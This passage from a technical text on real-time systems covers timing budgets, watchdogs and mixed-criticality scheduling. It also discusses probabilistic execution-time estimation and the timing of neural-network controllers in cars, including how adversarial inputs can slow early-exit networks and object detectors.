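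Timing analysis also suggests labelling each part of a precondition with the kind of reason behind it. Some parts follow from the code, such as the constraint that a sine and a cosine computed from one angle lie on a circle. Others are assertions, such as the claim that the car's own speed stays below 45 m/s, which a speed limiter can support. Others are scenarios, such as an intruder flying level, and a safety case should state the scenario alongside any result that depends on it. A verifier treats all three as constraints on the input, so the people who write the specification have to supply the labels.

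The methods for proving exclusions carry over to learned controllers less well than the labels do. A tool can prove that a path is infeasible because the program's code determines which paths exist. For a network in a closed loop, a model of the physics can sometimes serve the same purpose, if the model is right. But no code determines which images reach a camera or how fast an oncoming driver travels. At Volvo, after the tool had found the infeasible paths, people still had to supply the ranges of data from outside the program. For a network that reads sensors, such claims about the outside world can make up most of the precondition.

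## What real-time systems do when an excluded path runs

If an engineer wrongly excludes a path from a timing analysis, that path can still run, and the program may then take longer than its bound. Designers of real-time systems plan for this by giving each task (a program the computer runs repeatedly, such as the braking controller) a time budget. The operating system measures how much processor time each run uses.

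### Budgets and watchdogs

The simplest response to an overrun is to stop the task. *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (Vestal, 2007) describes aircraft computers that enforce a time budget for every task, a method called time partitioning. This lets critical and less critical software share a processor. Nobody has checked the less critical software thoroughly enough to rule out an infinite loop, but with an enforced budget of 5 milliseconds it can't take more than 5 milliseconds from the other tasks, whichever path it runs. The budget protects only those other tasks, because a task stopped early may not have produced its result.

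A watchdog is cruder. It is usually a separate hardware counter that the program has to reset at regular intervals. If the program is late, the counter runs out and restarts the computer. A restart helps if a temporary fault made the program get stuck. If an input caused the overrun and is still present after the restart, the program will overrun again, much as both of Ariane 5's inertial units failed on the same flight data.

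A monitor must not fail for the same reason as the task it checks. Esper, Nelissen and colleagues (2015), in *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?*, find this requirement in the aviation software standard DO-178C. If a task is late because something else is blocking the processor, a monitor that has to wait for the same processor will be late too. The response to an alarm depends on the application. An aircraft navigation system might only warn that its output is unreliable, because other instruments provide the same information.

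### Two budgets for one task

Vestal conjectures that the more certain engineers must be of a bound on a task's running time, the larger that bound tends to be. For a minor task, they might use the longest time seen in tests of normal operation. For a more important one, they might write tests meant to provoke slow runs, and for the most important they might analyse the code. Reserving the most cautious figure for every task would leave the processor idle much of the time. Vestal therefore gives each task several time budgets and checks each task's deadline using budgets only as certain as that task requires.

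Suppose a critical task and a less critical one each run once every 10 time units, with the critical one first. The critical task has an everyday budget of 3, based on tests, and a conservative budget of 6, based on an analysis of its code. The less critical task needs 5. Both tasks fit within the 10 units under the everyday budget (3 + 5 = 8) but not under the conservative one (6 + 5 = 11).

A conventional analysis would reject this design. Vestal's accepts it because the critical task finishes by 6 even on the conservative figure, and the less critical one finishes by 8 on the everyday figure. If the critical task runs past 3, the system drops the other task. The everyday budget is a scenario bound, but the designers have planned for when the scenario no longer holds. They have no such plan for a run longer than 6, so the conservative figure still needs a sound argument.

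Dropping the other task isn't necessary here, since the critical one runs first anyway, but it becomes necessary if the less critical task has a shorter deadline. Suppose that task needs 2 units every 4, which is the same load as before. It now has to go first, because if it waited 3 units for the critical task, it would finish at 5, after its deadline. The critical task runs from 2 to 4 and from 6 to 7, when it reaches its everyday budget. If the system then drops the other task, the critical one runs without interruption and finishes at 10, just in time. Otherwise it finishes at 12, which is too late.

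The rule of dropping less critical work after an overrun came after Vestal's paper. In *Mixed Criticality Systems*, Burns and Davis (2022) call this response a criticality mode change. The system starts in a normal mode and guarantees every deadline. When a task exceeds its everyday budget, the system switches to a high-criticality mode and guarantees only the deadlines of critical tasks.

The switch needs its own analysis because a system can meet its deadlines in each mode and still miss one while changing between them. If the conservative budget in the last example were 7 instead of 6, the critical task would finish at time 7 both in normal operation and when running alone on the processor. But if the system detected the overrun at time 7, with 4 units of work left, the task would finish at 11.

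Vestal tried the idea on task data from three avionics systems at Honeywell. The systems' enforced budgets were on average 21%, 72% and 34% longer than the longest times measured in tests. With Vestal's methods, every task in the first system could grow by 11% more than a conventional analysis would allow before the system missed a deadline. The gains for the other two were 42% and 59%, nearly all from a further technique that cuts a critical task into short slices so that it can run ahead of less critical ones. Vestal had to guess at suitable everyday budgets, using the measured times for most of them, so the gains are only indicative.

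Vestal's figures for the first system don't clearly support the conjecture. Budgets for the most critical tasks were 15% to 19% above the measured times, while most of those one level down were 26% to 32% above. This may be because engineers had tested the most critical tasks more thoroughly, so their measured times were closer to the true maximum. In *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, Graydon and Bate say the conjecture almost certainly holds when the longest time seen in tests is compared with the bound from a sound analysis of the code, since tests never overestimate the worst case and a sound analysis never underestimates it. They are less sure about other methods.

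### When the dropped task matters

System engineers object that a less critical task is still critical. The disagreement is partly over the word "criticality", which Graydon and Bate find researchers use for a task's importance, for confidence in its time bound, and for its safety integrity level, which determines how rigorously engineers have to develop it. These can differ. For example, a function with a high integrity level may be dangerous if its result is wrong but harmless if a correct result is late.

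Esper and colleagues give an example from ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. Two tasks may have failures that are equally severe and equally hard for the driver to control, yet one may get the lowest integrity level, A, and the other the highest, D, because the situations in which the failures arise are not equally likely. Dropping the level A task to save the level D task could then cause an equally bad accident. Burns and Davis add that the standard lets engineers build a high-integrity function from several different components with lower integrity levels. Dropping one of those components removes the redundancy that the safety argument relied on.

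Burns and Davis reply that a high-integrity system should never leave normal mode, and that the other mode exists mainly so that the analysis can guarantee the critical tasks. On this view, the mode change is excluded because it is rare, with a safe response in reserve. They accept that this is less convincing for cars, where overruns may actually occur.

Another reply is that the system doesn't have to drop the task altogether. The proof for the critical task only needs a limit on how much time the others take. Within that limit, the system can let a job that has already started finish, run the less critical tasks less often, or move them to another processor. In the first example, the critical task leaves 4 of the 10 units free even when it takes 6, so the other task could run a simplified version that needs at most 4. If the system must drop tasks, designers can rank them by importance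 separately from their integrity levels.

The system also has to return to normal. A simple rule is to wait until the processor is idle. In the first example this happens at time 6, so the less critical task resumes at time 10, having missed only one run. On a busy processor the wait can be long. Burns and Davis describe a faster "bailout" method, which returns the system to normal once other tasks have offset the overrun by finishing early or not running.

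Research on these questions has continued, and the 14th and final edition of Burns and Davis's review, *Mixed Criticality Systems* (2026), covers work up to the end of 2025.

### Paths that no test has run

An everyday budget based on tests excludes every path the tests didn't run, even if nobody claims those paths are impossible or knows they exist. Wilhelm and colleagues wrote in 2008 that most of industry commonly measured whole runs, although the longest measured time generally underestimates the worst case. Engineers often add a margin to that time, such as 20%. *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, 2019) points out that this margin guarantees nothing and comes from industrial practice and engineering judgement.

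The loop from the previous section, which takes 6,940 − 20s cycles for s from 0 to 99, shows how the margin can fail. If the tests use values of s from 80 to 99, the longest run takes 5,340 cycles. Adding 20% gives 6,408, which is less than the 6,940 cycles the loop takes when s is 0. If the tests had used values from 30 to 99, the same margin would have been enough. A tester can't tell from the measured times alone which case applies.

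Static analysis avoids this gap but can overestimate execution time. Graydon and Bate cite some bounds within 20% of the longest observed time, and overestimates of 100% or more on processors with several levels of cache.

Probabilistic methods try to calculate the margin from the measurements. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for rare events such as floods, to extrapolate from the measured times to longer ones that no test has reached. This gives a probability that a run will exceed any given budget. In an illustration by Burns and Davis, one run in 100,000 exceeds a budget of 55, and one run in a billion exceeds a budget of 70.

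A thousand test runs are only enough to directly estimate probabilities down to about one in a thousand, so a figure of one in a billion depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, note that the result is uncertain because somebody has to decide where the curve's tail begins. Methods based on general inequalities avoid that decision but can give much larger time budgets when very long runs are relatively common. Toba and colleagues propose a way to reduce this excess, intended for uses that include robots and autonomous driving.

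Choosing a different curve doesn't make up for a slow path that the tests missed. One remedy is to slow the program down during testing. *PUB* (Kosmidis, Abella and colleagues, 2014) adds harmless instructions to a program's branches until every path through the padded version is likely to take at least as long as any path through the original, so it hardly matters which path a test runs. The product can still use the original program. On two sets of benchmark programs, the resulting estimates were 5% and 11% higher than those from ordinary tests.

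Padding also covers paths that can't occur. In the loop, it would make every iteration at least as slow as one that runs both A and B, which raises the estimate back to about 11,000 cycles. This loses the tighter estimate a flow fact would have given, but nobody has to prove the flow fact. Padding also needs a processor whose cache chooses at random where to store data and what to replace, because on an ordinary cache the effect of an extra instruction on later ones is much harder to bound.

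*EPC Enacted*, by Mezzetti, Fernandez and colleagues, leaves the program's logic unchanged and calculates times for the paths that no test ran. The tests must run every block at least once, but not in every combination. A block may have run quickly because an earlier block on the same path had already loaded its data into the cache. The method adds a penalty to remove that advantage, then adds up the adjusted block times along each untested path. Mezzetti and colleagues used it on a railway application with a commercial timing tool, again on a processor with a randomised cache.

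Even tests that cover every path may not resemble real use. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean warn that there may be no single sample of inputs and hardware states that represents every way people will operate a system. In *Open Challenges for Probabilistic Measurement-Based Worst-Case Execution Time*, Jiménez Gil, Bate and colleagues (2017) point out that a program's longest paths often handle abnormal situations that are too dangerous to recreate, such as a tyre blowout in a car with computer-controlled steering. Engineers can simulate a blowout, but not entirely realistically.

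Jiménez Gil and colleagues also defend an occasional underestimate. In a well-designed system, a task that exceeds its estimate causes a missed deadline only if other tasks are also near their limits, and the system has further protection if that happens. This is reasonable when slow runs are independent, but a blowout could send the steering, braking and stability programs down their longest paths at the same moment. Multiplying their separate probabilities would then greatly underestimate the chance that they all overrun together.

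### How long a neural network takes

A plain feed-forward network is easier to time than most programs. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. The number of neurons and connections is fixed, so the program runs nearly the same instructions whether the input shows an empty road or a queue of cars. The network's structure determines the loop bounds, and there are hardly any infeasible paths to exclude.

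In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied a small racing car steered by a neural network that uses laser distance measurements. The network has 24,320 connections and has to give a command every 100 milliseconds, during which the car travels up to 24 cm. They translated the trained network into simple C code for Patmos, a processor with predictable timing, and used an analysis tool to prove that each command takes at most 82.83 milliseconds.

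That bound applies to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with the same number of binary places. With floating-point numbers, the bound for the same network rose to 3,235 milliseconds, 39 times as long, so most of the difficulty came from the arithmetic. Pearce and colleagues explain that the execution time of floating-point calculations is hard to predict, which makes the analysis inaccurate. A proof about the network's outputs would also have to cover the fixed-point version.

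They also compared their code with TensorFlow Lite, a widely used library for running networks on small devices. Over a million runs on a Raspberry Pi, the library took 0.096 milliseconds on average, about a tenth of the time their code needed. But its slowest run took 2.269 milliseconds, 24 times its average, while the slowest run of their code took 1.401 milliseconds. The library's optimisations lower the average time but make the slowest runs harder to predict. It also needs a full operating system, which prevents the kind of analysis that produced the 82.83-millisecond figure.

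The study is old, and its network is tiny by current standards. A classic 60,000-parameter network for recognising handwritten digits already had an execution-time bound of 752 milliseconds on the same processor. A camera-based controller would need much faster hardware, which is usually harder to analyse.

Some networks take longer on certain inputs. An early-exit network computes a confidence score at several points and stops as soon as the score is high enough. Suppose such a network has four stages of 20 milliseconds each, and that 90% of images need only the first stage while the rest need all four. The average time is 26 milliseconds, but the worst case is 80. The worst case is easy to bound by assuming that every stage runs. An engineer who sets the time budget at 40 milliseconds because most images are easy has in effect excluded the difficult ones.

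An attacker could choose those images deliberately. Methods that find small changes to make a network mislabel an image could instead find changes that keep the network's confidence low at every exit. If the attack succeeds, each image takes 80 milliseconds, about three times the average, even if the final label is correct.

Object detectors can have a similar weakness in the processing that follows the network. They typically propose many overlapping boxes around possible objects, and a separate step removes the duplicates. If that step compares every pair of n boxes, it makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. An image that makes the detector propose 10,000 boxes instead of 100 therefore increases the number of comparisons from 4,950 to almost 50 million.

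A cap on the number of boxes restores a fixed time bound, as a loop bound does in other programs, but the detector then has to discard any boxes over the cap. If it keeps the 1,000 with the highest confidence, an attacker who can produce 1,000 convincing false boxes may displace the one around a pedestrian. The detector would then finish on time, but its output would omit the pedestrian.

With early exits, the system can similarly use the answer from the last completed stage when the time budget runs out. This meets the deadline, but the network's confidence at that stage was still too low for it to stop. Alternatively, the system can skip the command and keep using the previous one. Pearce and colleagues note that each missed deadline adds an error to the racing car's steering and that enough of them may cause a crash. One late command may therefore be tolerable, but an attacker or a long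 stretch of difficult images can cause many in a row.

### Late commands and wrong commands

A budget check needs only a clock, so it detects an overrun whether the cause is a false flow fact, an unexpected cache state or a path that nobody thought of. Engineers don't have to predict which exclusion will fail. The check can also detect the overrun before the deadline. When the critical task in the first example exceeds its everyday budget of 3, it has 7 units left before its deadline and needs at most 3 of them.

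A wrong command often gives no such signal. At 60 m/s and 330 m, the braking network outputs zero on time and in the right format, and zero is the right command in most traffic. A speed monitor would catch this case but would miss the faulty radar's reading of 44 m/s.

The car can check some commands directly. The braking rule is short enough to evaluate while driving, and an output of zero when d is at most v²/10 is wrong whatever the cause. At 60 m/s this check would first raise an alarm at 360 m, which leaves no room for delay, so it would need a margin, just as a budget is set well below the deadline. A controller that steers from camera images usually has no formula to check against.

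The remedy is also different. Dropping a less critical task gives the critical one more time, so the same program reaches the right result. The braking network would output zero again on the same measurements however much time it had, so the car needs a different controller.
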